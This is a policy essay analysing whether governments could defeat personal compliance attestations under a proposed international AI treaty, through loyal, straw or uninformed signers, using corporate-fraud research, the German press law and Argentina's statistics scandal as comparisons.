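# Can a state empty personal attestations under an AI treaty? Loyal signers, state-run laboratories and party oversight

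## What a personal attestation is and whom it is meant to deter

A personal attestation is a statement in which a named individual declares that an organisation is complying with a rule, and accepts punishment if the declaration is knowingly false. US company law has relied on such statements since 2002. Some researchers who study how countries might police an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) now propose that people who work at AI developers sign similar statements at regular intervals, declaring that no prohibited work is under way. A verification authority would collect the statements from these signers and check compliance with the treaty.

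The difficulty starts when a government that belongs to the treaty wants to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above 10^24 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the limit by the paper's estimate. Suppose a government joins such a treaty, decides a year later that it must not fall behind, and secretly orders one of its laboratories to train a model well above the ceiling. On the next reporting date, the laboratory's head of research has to sign a statement that no such run is taking place, even though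 she knows that one is.

If an official signs a false attestation, she commits a crime. If she refuses, the verification authority is missing a signature and starts asking why. The treaty requires her signature because both outcomes are awkward for a government that is violating it. But the government may be able to escape both more easily by replacing her with somebody who will sign whatever it wants. This is signer substitution. It could work even if the penalty for lying is severe and certain, because a penalty only deters a person who would rather not lie. The treaty therefore needs an independent signer, meaning someone who knows the facts, faces the penalty, can refuse to sign, and did not get the job because the would-be violator trusted them to lie.

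### The Sarbanes-Oxley model

The usual model for personal attestation is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002. Two of its sections are relevant here. Section 302 (U.S. Code, 2010) applies to companies that file periodic reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. It requires the principal executive officer and the principal financial officer, or whoever performs similar functions, to each certify every annual and quarterly report.

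Each officer certifies that he or she has reviewed the report, that to the officer's knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. Because of the qualifier about knowledge, an executive who arranges never to hear bad news could sign without lying. Congress partly closed this loophole by requiring the same officers to certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that they designed those controls so that material information reaches them, and that they evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, large or small, involving managers or staff with a significant role in those controls. An officer who set up no such controls has therefore signed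 a false statement, even if he or she didn't know about the fraud.

Section 906 supplies the criminal penalty. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the chief executive and chief financial officer attach a written statement to each periodic report that contains financial statements. In it they certify that the report fully complies with the securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An honest mistake is not punished under this section, but an officer who certifies knowing that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. The section doesn't define "knowing" or "wilfully", but in US criminal law wilfulness usually means, roughly, that the person also knew the conduct was unlawful.

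The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) fixed the wording of the section 302 certificate. An officer may not change even a trivial phrase, and so cannot sign a softened version. It also applied the requirement to foreign companies that file annual reports in the United States. The SEC can bring an action over a false certificate, and private parties can sue under the general anti-fraud rules.

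Congress also anticipated in 2002 that a company might move abroad to avoid signing. Section 302 therefore provides that a company can't weaken the certificate's legal force by reincorporating or moving its offices outside the country. The drafters did not have to consider evasion by the state itself.

### Scher's proposal for AI developers

The AI version comes from *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers how to verify restrictions on AI research, which the 2025 draft treaty would impose alongside its limits on training runs. Research is harder to detect than frontier training, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (a high-end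 Nvidia AI chip) to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Since monitoring hardware reveals so little about research, it makes sense to ask the people involved.

Scher lists 28 verification mechanisms and sorts them into four groups by target. Eight target covert projects, meaning prohibited work at an organisation or site that nobody has reported to the verification authority. Twelve are for declared organisations, meaning developers that have reported themselves to the authority and accepted monitoring. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three concern the spread of dangerous models and methods. Attestation is in the second group. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits, and places attestation sixth of the twelve, behind mechanisms including automated code review, resident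 auditors and monitoring software on employees' devices.

Under the proposal, high-risk organisations would periodically submit statements that no restricted research is active or planned, signed by several independent employees, for example five or more from different divisions. This is called a multi-party attestation. Scher names Sarbanes-Oxley as the precedent, but the two differ in important ways.

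Sarbanes-Oxley binds the two people at the top of a company, who answer for a document that outsiders can compare with bank records and invoices. Scher's five signers may work anywhere in the organisation, and they attest only that they know of no prohibited research. An engineer can truthfully sign that statement while the division next door is doing such research, so five signatures from people who know nothing provide little assurance. Requiring several signers means that a lie needs several liars, spread across teams with different managers and loyalties, and any one of them can prevent it from succeeding. This safeguard works only to the extent that each of the five is fully independent.

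The proposal also leaves some things open. It doesn't fix how often "periodically" is, or say what makes an employee independent. The penalty is open too: the 2025 draft treaty requires only that each party "prohibits and prevents" restricted research, and Scher thinks prison sentences plausible. Above all, nothing settles who chooses the five. If the organisation chooses, or the government standing behind it, substitution needs no trick at all. (Having the verification authority draw names at random is one possible answer among several.)

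Scher judges that attestation is easy to implement but "would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary". The first claim is easy to believe, since the SEC estimated in 2002 that certification would add about five hours of work to a foreign company's annual report. Scher gives no argument for the second claim and doesn't say which adversary is meant, but elsewhere describes covert state projects as highly competent at security, so a state is at least the natural candidate. In the conclusion, Scher names whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most likely ways to find covert projects, and automated checks as the best way to watch declared organisations, and mentions attestation only as easy to set up.

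### Three kinds of violator

Scher sorts likely violators by resources and visibility, from secret state programmes through established, generally law-abiding developers to rogue academics. A violator's relationship to its own government is more useful for judging a signature.

In the first case, a company deceives its government. Its executives want to continue banned research, but the government has joined the treaty and means to keep it. A signer's fear of punishment for a false attestation is then well founded, because police and prosecutors support the treaty. A signer who refuses can report the company to them, and so can one who is dismissed for refusing. Replacing signers is therefore dangerous for the company, because each person it pushes out has a grievance and is a potential witness.

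A company may instead have tacit state approval. Officials suspect what it is doing and prefer not to look, but they have ordered nothing and would deny having approved it. Signers may be less safe later than they are today. If the government changes, or a foreign intelligence service publishes what it has found, they are the obvious people to blame, and no minister has promised to protect them. An attestation probably still deters some people in this case, because a cautious employee might well refuse to sign a false one with only tacit approval.

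In a state-directed violation, the government orders or approves the breach. Nearly everything that helped in the first case is now a hindrance. The authority a frightened signer would normally turn to is the one that gave the order, and a dismissed signer who complains may be accused of leaking state secrets. Even if the treaty's drafters ensure that anyone who signs falsely faces punishment whatever the home government wants, that government still has a great deal of influence over who signs, and several ways to use it.

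A state that wants to violate the treaty can appoint loyal people to the posts whose holders sign. It can put forward a straw signer, who carries the liability but has no control over the work. It can move the training run to a state-run laboratory, meaning a military, ministry or state-owned body that develops AI under managers the state appoints. It can leave the run where it is and let a party organisation (a unit of the ruling party inside the company or institute, with a say in appointments or major decisions) give the real orders. Or it can set up a covert project, where nobody signs anything. In each case there will be insiders, people who know enough about the work to reveal the violation, whether or not they sign.

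Personal attestation was designed for cases where a company cheats without its government's approval. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive who signs a false certificate is personally exposed to people the company doesn't control: a regulator that can investigate, courts that can imprison, and private investors who can sue. A treaty that borrows the certificate doesn't automatically gain such independent enforcers. A government that catches a company cheating may also decide that it likes the results and adopt the fraud as a state programme, with the same people signing the same form.

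### In existing arms control, the state declares

Arms control has usually put the duty to declare on states rather than individuals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher summarises it, states parties declare their relevant activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Convention's verification body, and give its inspectors access to facility records. If a declaration is false, the state is in breach. Whether the official who drew it up is held personally responsible depends on that state's own law.

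Such a declaration is useful even if nobody believes it. A government that intends to cheat will file the same paperwork as one that doesn't, but inspectors can compare that paperwork with what they find. Failing to declare an activity that should have been listed is evidence of a breach, without any further proof of motive. The Convention therefore combines declarations with intrusive rights. Inspectors may interview facility personnel, and states may demand a short-notice challenge inspection at any facility in any state party, with no right of refusal. According to Scher, no state has yet demanded one.

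A personal attestation would add an individual's statement to the state's declaration. The hope is that the signer's interests differ from the government's, and that the signer would rather embarrass a ministry than go to prison for it. The verification authority would then learn something it could not learn from any state declaration. But if the government has picked the signer for loyalty, the attestation only repeats the state's declaration under a different name.

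### What existed in late 2026

As of September 2026, no binding AI treaty was in force. The closest is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, but Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reported that only the European Union had deposited one. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed without ratifying. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no ceiling on training runs for anyone to attest to.

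The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, had talked about AI but put little in writing. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational. A few days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump rejected any "globalist" AI regulation at the same APEC summit, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Scher and colleagues had conceded a year earlier that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and little in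 these reports suggests that it has since appeared.

Company heads have, however, signed one recent document on AI safety by name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). It commits each company to four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

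The accord leaves the companies a good deal of freedom. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Trump called it morally binding. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, whereas section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley specifies which officers must sign. The quoted text contains no periodic certificate and no penalty. The six executives made promises about how they would run their companies, but none certified that something was already true, as a chief financial officer must every quarter. The text therefore contains no statement of fact that a prosecutor could charge any of them with lying about.

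## The argument that a state can make the signature worthless

An independent signer has to know the facts, be exposed to the penalty, be free to refuse, and be chosen by someone other than the would-be violator. A government that wants a false signature has to defeat only one of these conditions.

Suppose a laboratory is training a banned model and its head of research has to sign a statement that it is not. If the laboratory moves the work to a building she cannot enter and tells her that the missing chips are under repair, she will sign in good faith, and the penalty for lying will give her no reason to refuse. If the ministry instead gives her post to a colleague of 85 who is gravely ill, he may know all about the run, but he would serve only a few months of a 20-year sentence before he died. The state could also leave her in her post, knowing about the run, and have a security officer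 tell her that a refusal will be treated as leaking a secret and that her husband will lose his university job. She would still fear prison for lying, but less than she feared the consequences of refusing.

The ministry could also promote her deputy, who has told a friend there that he thinks the treaty is a mistake and that he would sign anything. He knows about the run, he has 30 years of liberty to lose, and nobody is threatening him. The ministry chooses him because the penalty would not deter him.

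The condition about selection is stricter than it needs to be, because a government can appoint an honest person for ordinary reasons, and she may refuse to lie as readily as anyone. But outsiders can often find out who appointed a signer and rarely why, so a verification authority would do better to ask who appointed her than why. A signer's knowledge is easier to test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking whether the people a state sends to be interviewed know what their supposed roles would require. There is no comparable test for willingness to lie. Polygraphs are the obvious candidate, but Scher notes that their reliability for screening has not been scientifically established.

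### When a signer refuses

A simple rule describes the signer's choice. Let p be the chance that a false signature eventually brings punishment, S the severity of that punishment, and C the cost that the state can impose on her for refusing. She refuses when

p × S > C.

In an invented example, a person who signs falsely has a one-in-two chance of spending 12 years in prison under the treaty, so by lying she loses 6 years of ordinary life on average. If the worst the state will do is stall her career, which she considers as bad as losing 2 years, she refuses to sign. If the state can jail her for 8 years on a secrecy charge, she signs, even though the treaty's penalty is the same.

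The rule leaves out a good deal. A promotion that the state offers for signing belongs in C, since she gives it up by refusing. Conscience counts against signing, and patriotism may count in favour, so two people in the same post under the same threat can decide differently. Criminologists also doubt the formula's implication that doubling a sentence (S) deters as much as doubling the chance of getting caught (p). Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from recent reviews of the evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment. According to the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency whose bulletin draws on Nagin's work, even draconian punishment deters poorly when offenders see only a slim chance of getting caught. So even if a lie is certain to be punished once discovered, the signer will still consider how likely it is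 to be discovered.

The treaty's drafters can influence p and S, but the home government has most of the influence over C. This is where a state differs most from a company. A company can dismiss a person who refuses, and perhaps damage her reputation, but it has less power over her if other employers want her. *Managing Earnings for My Boss?* (Wu, 2017) compared chief financial officers who had won a national award with similar ones who hadn't. The winners' career opportunities and pay rose sharply, and their chief executives' power over them fell substantially. An AI researcher with offers from three rival laboratories is in a similar position, unless her government declares her knowledge secret and refuses to let her leave.

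### Why the most willing candidate is enough

A state that picks the signers needs only a handful of people who are unusually willing to risk prison for their government. An attestation therefore can't be judged by whether a typical researcher would take that risk.

A made-up example shows how large the difference is. A laboratory has 200 employees who are eligible to sign, of whom 60 would sign a statement they knew to be false and 140 would refuse. The treaty requires five signatures, the number Scher gives as an example. If the five signers are chosen at random, the chance that all of them would sign the false statement is about 0.2% (roughly 0.3 to the fifth power).

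A state that can choose its signers picks five of the 60 willing staff and is certain to get its signatures. It would still be certain if only five of the 200 were willing, although five signers drawn at random would be those five only about once in 2.5 billion draws. Making the staff more honest therefore helps greatly against a state that can't choose its signers, but doesn't help against one that can until fewer than five people are willing.

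The treaty might instead name five posts, such as the head of research and the head of computing, and require whoever holds them to sign. On average, 3.5 of the five holders would refuse and the state would have to replace them. The chance that it would have to replace at least three is about 84%. That is much harder than picking five names from a staff list. The replacements would also need to be plausible in those posts, and very few of the 60 willing employees may be.

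The state can have "certainty" only if it knows who the 60 are. People don't usually say that they would commit a crime for the government, so officials have to guess from careers, family ties and party records. If each guess is right 95% of the time, all five sign in only 77% of cases. In the rest, at least one person the state asks to lie refuses, and she now knows about the violation if she didn't before.

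The state can also increase the number of people willing to sign. If it raises the penalty for refusing until 180 of the 200 would sign, five signers picked at random will all comply 59% of the time. The state can therefore often get all five signatures by intimidating the people it already has, without selecting signers for loyalty.

### The four premises

The argument that a state can make personal attestations worthless rests on four premises:

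1. The state controls who signs.
2. People who will sign a falsehood exist, and the state can get them at low cost.
3. Putting them in place does not itself reveal the violation.
4. An attestation works only through the personal risk that it places on the signers.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, because the state easily obtains false signatures without raising suspicion and the attestation has no other way of doing any good. If either of the first two is false, an attestation can still deter in the way its designers intended. If only the third or fourth is false, the requirement may still make the violation harder to hide, even though the signatures may all be lies.

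*Control over who signs* covers both which posts carry the duty and who holds them. If a treaty named only the posts, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, a violating state that controls the developer would still choose who fills them. If an outside body chose the signers, the state in the example would be back at 0.24% and would have to coerce people it had not picked.

The best evidence here on whether a state can easily find willing signers comes from research on secret police. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel (2019) studied who joined Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of repression in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. They had career records for all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion. Officers who had done badly at the academy were more likely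 to serve. For an otherwise average infantry officer, the predicted chance of serving was 2.5% if he graduated at the top of his class and 9% if he graduated at the bottom.

Scharpf and Gläßel explain this by the army's structure. It had few senior posts, and it forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion. Those with poor records could rescue their careers by taking work that better-placed colleagues avoided. Members of the battalion reached higher ranks and stayed in the security apparatus longer, and the weakest graduates gained most. The regime therefore rewarded loyalty with promotions that it had to give to somebody anyway. They also warn that the threat of legal punishment is unlikely to deter the people with the worst prospects and may even strengthen their dominance. Under the decision rule, such a person has less to lose by lying and more to lose by refusing.

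At an AI laboratory, the state would be asking for a signature, which is much less than torture and suggests that more people would agree. But competence matters more there. Scharpf and Gläßel cite earlier theoretical work in which dictators prefer less able officials because able ones have other options. A state can manage with a mediocre signer, but if the treaty requires the head of research to sign, it may have to put a mediocre scientist in charge of the research.

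The supply of people is also limited. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, and makes what Scher calls a speculative guess that a ban would cut total effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the number of people fell in proportion, 20,000 researchers would become 200 at the low end. Many of them would live in other countries, and the state would also need people to do the work, but finding five signers should not be hard. The premise looks sound for any large state with an established AI industry, but weaker for a small one with a single good laboratory.

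Signers who are willing to lie for the state are not necessarily reliable, though. Scharpf and Gläßel have since extended their research to 15,000 Argentine officers. The University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026) reports that officers whose careers had stalled sometimes joined repressive units to impress the ruler, and sometimes joined coups in the hope of doing better under the next one. A signer who lies for a promotion may likewise change sides for a better offer.

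The argument assumes that a state can replace its signers without revealing anything. Replacing one official before a reporting date looks like ordinary turnover, but replacing three of five, all in posts that carry the duty to sign, gives foreign intelligence services a reason to look more closely. If they notice, the attestation requirement has alerted them to a possible violation even though every signature is false. The state can reduce this risk by installing loyal people years before it needs them, but then it must either plan the violation years ahead or staff its laboratories for loyalty in case it ever wants to cheat.

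The argument assumes that only the signers' risk matters. This is probably the weakest of its four premises, because a frontier training run needs many more people than an attestation needs signatures. Those other people know about the run, and a false attestation gives them a specific written claim to contradict. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes individuals who come forward with evidence as a key source of information, and makes mistreating them itself a violation. None of this depends on the signers being honest. But a state can choose its engineers for loyalty too. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might involve only a small group of well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance, and that with enough compartmentalisation and loyalty all the accomplices might lie.

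### What finance chiefs do under pressure

Freedom to refuse is the condition a state can attack without replacing anyone. Corporate fraud offers a way to test whether personal liability is enough to make people refuse. A company's chief financial officer usually knows the accounts and faces legal penalties if they are false, but the chief executive can fire her. If liability were enough, chief financial officers would rarely take part in fraud unless they stood to gain from it.

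Feng, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?*, examined whether finance chiefs manipulate the accounts for their own profit or because they give in to the chief executive. The sample consisted of 676 firms that the SEC accused of manipulating their financial statements between 1982 and 2005, according to *Who Cooks the Books?*, an account from the Foster School of Business at the university where two of the researchers worked. The researchers could not observe motives directly, so they compared these firms with others that had not faced such accusations and looked for the pattern each explanation would predict.

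Some of the finance chiefs who took part lost their jobs, and others faced fines, restrictions on future employment or criminal charges. Yet their pay depended on the share price no more than that of finance chiefs at the comparison firms, so they had no unusual financial reason to cheat. The chief executives of the manipulating firms had stronger financial incentives and more power than their counterparts. Feng and colleagues also found, in the SEC's enforcement documents, that chief executives were more likely than finance chiefs to be described as having orchestrated the fraud and to have to give up the gains.

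The result most relevant to signer substitution is that these firms lost finance chiefs at a significantly higher rate than the comparison firms in the three years before the manipulation began. The researchers read this as a sign that some had refused to take part and lost their jobs for it. If so, the chief executives used both methods open to a state, pressuring the finance chiefs they had and replacing some who wouldn't give in. But a firm in financial trouble may also lose its finance chief for ordinary reasons and start falsifying its accounts because of the same trouble, and the turnover figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

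Feng and colleagues also note that they assume the finance chiefs knew about the manipulation, which will be wrong in some cases, and that some of the comparison firms may have committed fraud that the SEC never found. Most of the study period also came before Sarbanes-Oxley, so we can learn little from the study about whether signing a certificate would have made anyone more determined to resist.

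Who appointed the people around the chief executive also seems to matter. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and less likely to be caught, when a larger share of their top executives and directors had been appointed during the current chief executive's tenure. The result held when they tested it using the deaths of executives and directors, which change the leadership for reasons mostly unrelated to fraud. Ties from a shared university or former employer, by contrast, had mostly insignificant effects on detection. This supports the selection condition in its stricter form, since the chief executives need not have chosen anyone for willingness to lie.

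Neither study shows how often a state would succeed. Feng and colleagues began with firms that the SEC had accused of manipulation, so they couldn't count the chief executives who gave up because a finance chief refused. The participants may also have thought they were unlikely to be caught, and a treaty with better detection would change that calculation. The research does show, fairly convincingly, that serious legal exposure doesn't by itself make a subordinate independent of the person who controls her job.

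A state can put much more pressure on a signer than a chief executive can. It can threaten her with prison as well as dismissal, and it can tell her that the lie protects her country, while a chief executive who wants to inflate earnings has no real equivalent to that appeal. A state is also harder to restrain. Feng and colleagues suggest giving the board or its audit committee more say in hiring, assessing and keeping the finance chief. Khanna and colleagues found that an independent audit committee was the only standard safeguard that counteracted the effect of the chief executive's appointments. Both remedies rely on somebody inside the organisation whom the chief executive doesn't control. If the state directs the violation, that person would have to come from outside the country, with powers that the government had accepted before it decided to cheat.

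## Appointing loyal signers and straw signers

Suppose a ministry decides to appoint its own head of research before the next reporting date. It could appoint a loyalist, who knows about the banned training run and will lie about it. It could appoint a straw signer to take the punishment if the truth comes out. Or it could appoint an honest person and make sure she never learns of the run, so that she signs a false statement she believes is true.

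The loyalist comes closest to what the treaty requires, and fails only the condition about selection. A law against knowingly false statements covers his conduct exactly, and a prosecutor with evidence of the run should have little trouble convicting him. But he accepted that risk when he took the job, so the law did not deter him.

A straw signer fails the same condition and often the knowledge condition too, since nobody needs to brief a person who directs no work. If he knew that the statement was false, he can be prosecuted, but the people who ordered the run stay free and can find another straw signer. A prosecutor may be unable to prove that he knew anything if he deliberately avoided asking.

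The uninformed signer may have complete integrity. She would refuse to sign if she knew the truth, so the ministry has to keep it from her. A law against knowingly false statements wouldn't apply to her, because she believed what she signed. She will also be very convincing in an interview, at least until somebody asks about details that a head of research ought to know.

### Germany's sitting editors

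Newspapers in the German Empire routinely used straw signers. The press law of 1874 prohibited censorship but required every issue to name a responsible editor (English translation in German History in Documents and Images, *Imperial Press Law (May 7, 1874)*). He had to live in Germany, hold civil rights and be legally able to manage his own affairs. If an article broke the criminal law, for example by insulting the emperor, the courts had to punish him as the perpetrator unless special circumstances ruled out his guilt.

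Gerland's 1889 essay on the editor's criminal liability, *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs*, traces the idea to a French law of July 1828. A newspaper company had to nominate one or more managers and report their names to the police. A manager then signed a copy of every issue, which the authorities kept. This signature comes close to a personal attestation. The French state could no longer sustain official censorship, so it gave the censor's job to the manager, a private person, and punished him when he failed at it. He was liable even if he had been ill or away, or was a straw man who could not have recognised the offence.

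The German law was less strict about the responsible editor. Some earlier German laws had required newspapers to give the authorities his name in advance, but the 1874 law did not, and a newspaper could change him with every issue. According to Gerland, the law didn't require him to do any editing either. A publisher who knowingly let the paper name the wrong person as editor faced up to six months in prison. But Gerland took the right person to be whoever had actually accepted the liability, so a paper could correctly name a willing figurehead.

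Newspapers, above all Social Democratic ones, kept what Germans called a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", from *sitzen*, which means both to sit and to serve time. His name appeared in the paper, and he went to prison when a court convicted him, while the people who actually ran the paper kept working.

The practice is a problem for supporters of personal attestation, because newspapers found people to sign even though the sitting editor was almost certain to be caught. The offence was in print, his name was in the same issue, and the publisher had to give the local police a free copy as soon as distribution began. This means p was close to 1 in the previous section's rule, under which a signer refuses when p × S > C.

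One reason is that S was fairly small. *Political Offenders vs. Common Criminals* (de Groot) reports that when a court gave August Müller, editor of the *Magdeburger Volksstimme*, four years for insulting the monarch, most of the socialist press considered the sentence excessive. A false attestation under an AI treaty might bring 20 years. The socialist movement also made prison easier to bear. *By Other Means* (Hall 1974) notes that its newspapers printed prisoners' release dates and sometimes encouraged readers to welcome the prisoners at the gates.

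Lawmakers had foreseen that supporters might pay an editor's fines for him. Article 16 of the press law banned newspapers from asking for money to cover fines or publicly acknowledging contributions. Any money they raised this way went to the local poor-relief fund. But the law could not stop an editor's comrades from treating him as a hero when he left prison.

The state might also have tried to exhaust the supply of sitting editors. A responsible editor had to hold civil rights, which a court could strip from people convicted of certain crimes. De Groot explains that insulting the monarch was not one of those crimes, so the press law allowed an editor who had served his sentence for it to put his name on the paper again. A conviction for high treason, however, could lead to the loss of civil rights. Rudolf Oestreich, editor of an anarchist journal, was sentenced to four years in a penitentiary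 for publishing an article on anarchism and antimilitarism, and lost his civil rights for another four. While he was without them, he could not legally have been a responsible editor. A similar ban under a treaty would at least stop a state from using the same straw signer twice, although a large state could easily find another.

Hall gives totals for Social Democrats as a whole, so it is hard to say how many of those imprisoned were sitting editors. From 1890 to the summer of 1895 the courts sentenced Social Democrats to at least 433 years in prisons and penitentiaries and fined them 148,598 marks. In the twelve years of the earlier anti-socialist law, prison sentences came to at least 831 years. These totals include people convicted of perjury and other offences unrelated to newspapers. They suggest that many members of the movement would accept prison, and a paper needed such people if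 it was to keep finding editors.

The German newspapers evaded a state that had police, prosecutors and an obvious interest in catching the real editors. In a state-directed violation, the government is in the newspapers' position, and a foreign verification authority has to do the prosecutor's job without its own police in the country. But one advantage the newspapers had over a violating state was that their staff believed in the cause and knew that their readers did too. A straw signer at a secret AI project may believe in his country's cause just as strongly, but nobody can praise him in public while the project stays secret.

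### Editors who had not read the article

Gerland complains that responsible editors often claimed in their defence not to have read an article, and that some deliberately left a risky one unread to avoid responsibility for it. The Reichsgericht, the Empire's highest court, excused an editor only if exceptional circumstances would have stopped even a conscientious one from doing the job, such as a serious illness or a typesetter who changed the text. A minor illness or a voluntary absence was no excuse. An editor couldn't even plead that he didn't understand the language of the article, because in the court's view the liability existed for exactly such cases.

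Richard Loening, a law professor at Jena whose book Gerland had been discussing, thought the court had misread the law. In his published reply, *Nochmals die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit des Redakteurs*, he imagines an editor who takes a short holiday and leaves his name on the paper. While he is away, the paper prints a state secret without his knowledge. On the court's approach, the editor is guilty of treason and goes to a penitentiary for at least two years, although his only fault was forgetting to appoint a deputy.

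Loening read the law as merely presuming that the editor had knowingly published the article. An editor who could prove that he hadn't known, even if that was because he had been careless, escaped the full penalty but faced a separate charge of negligence, with a fine of up to 1,000 marks or up to a year in custody. Loening would still have convicted, as an accomplice, an editor who knew that the contributions included something treasonous and skipped his checks because he didn't want to stop it. Loening also pointed out that the court's approach made the negligence offence redundant, since every careless editor already counted as a perpetrator.

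Anyone drafting an attestation rule faces much the same choice. If the rule punishes only signers who know the statement is false, as section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley does, an uninformed signer is safe and the state has a strong reason to appoint one. If the rule follows the Reichsgericht, a head of research can go to prison for a secret that others kept from her. Careful people will then avoid the post, and it will tend to go to straw signers, who already expect to be punished.

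Loening's lesser offence looks like the better model, because it gives an honest signer a reason to ask questions without treating her mistakes as lies. The certificates about internal controls under section 302 do something similar. But both depend on her being able to check what she is signing. If a secrecy law keeps her out of a building, her only careful option is to refuse to sign, and the state may then replace her with somebody less careful.

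The press law also dealt with newspapers too large for one person to read. It allowed several responsible editors if the paper made clear which part each had edited, and Gerland recommends separate editors for politics and the arts pages. If each of Scher's five signers likewise had to answer for a named team or computing cluster, and not only for what they knew, the state would find it harder to keep all five uninformed. It would have to either deceive the signer responsible for the team or cluster carrying out the run or replace her with a loyalist.

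### Argentina's price index

A state that wants a false official statement can also remove the person who would refuse to make it. In January 2007 Graciela Bevacqua ran the consumer price index at INDEC, Argentina's national statistics institute. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, had pressed her to name the shops the institute surveyed, which were confidential by law. She resisted, and the government replaced her with Beatriz Paglieri, an ally of Moreno. Official inflation soon fell well below what private economists were measuring. The lower figure saved the government money because payments on part of its debt rose with the index.

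The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the official figures without the institute's help. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he collected the prices that the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries posted online between October 2007 and March 2011. An index built from these prices came close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, it showed inflation of about 20% a year, while the official rate was about 8%. Supermarket prices leave out rent and most services, so the true gap may have been somewhat different. But the method worked in the other four countries, so it is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

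The government responded by making independent estimates risky to publish. In 2011 it fined several private consultants, including Bevacqua, for their inflation figures. Opposition members of Congress then began to publish an average of private estimates, in effect acting as signers, because parliamentary immunity protected them from punishment.

The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013, about six years after Bevacqua's removal. Argentina was the first member it had censured for inaccurate data. The government introduced a new index in 2014, but official inflation figures became broadly credible only after a new government took office in December 2015 and rebuilt the index. The Fund lifted the censure in November 2016, almost ten years after Bevacqua lost her post.

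Few people believed Argentina's false price index, since anyone there could compare it with their shopping bills, yet it still determined what the government paid its bondholders. A state that wants to cheat could benefit from a false attestation in the same way if other governments doubted it but couldn't prove it was false, or didn't want to act. They would also find an attestation harder to check than a price index, because training runs aren't publicly visible the way shop prices are.

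Paglieri's appointment shows how easily a government can replace an official. It is weaker evidence of whether a replacement would risk a long sentence, because Paglieri did not work under a treaty that threatened her with prison for a false figure. While that government was in power, the penalties that did exist fell on the official who had refused to cooperate, who lost her post and was later fined.

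### A director whom foreigners trusted

Foreign pressure can help put an independent person in a post, but it may not keep him there. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for drug testing in sport, declared Russia's national agency, RUSADA, non-compliant in November 2015 after investigators exposed widespread doping. To be reinstated, RUSADA had to show that it was independent, and WADA insisted, among other things, on an independent chair for RUSADA's supervisory board. In August 2017 Yuri Ganus, who came from business rather than sport, became RUSADA's director general.

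WADA reinstated RUSADA in September 2018, on condition that Russia hand over data from the Moscow laboratory at the centre of the scandal. WADA's investigators obtained the data in January 2019 and found that somebody had deleted and altered records. Ganus, who had no control over the laboratory, said publicly that the data had been changed and called for new leadership in Russian sport. In December 2019, when his agency formally disputed the sanctions WADA had imposed over the data, he sent the letter of dispute but attached a statement that he disagreed with it.

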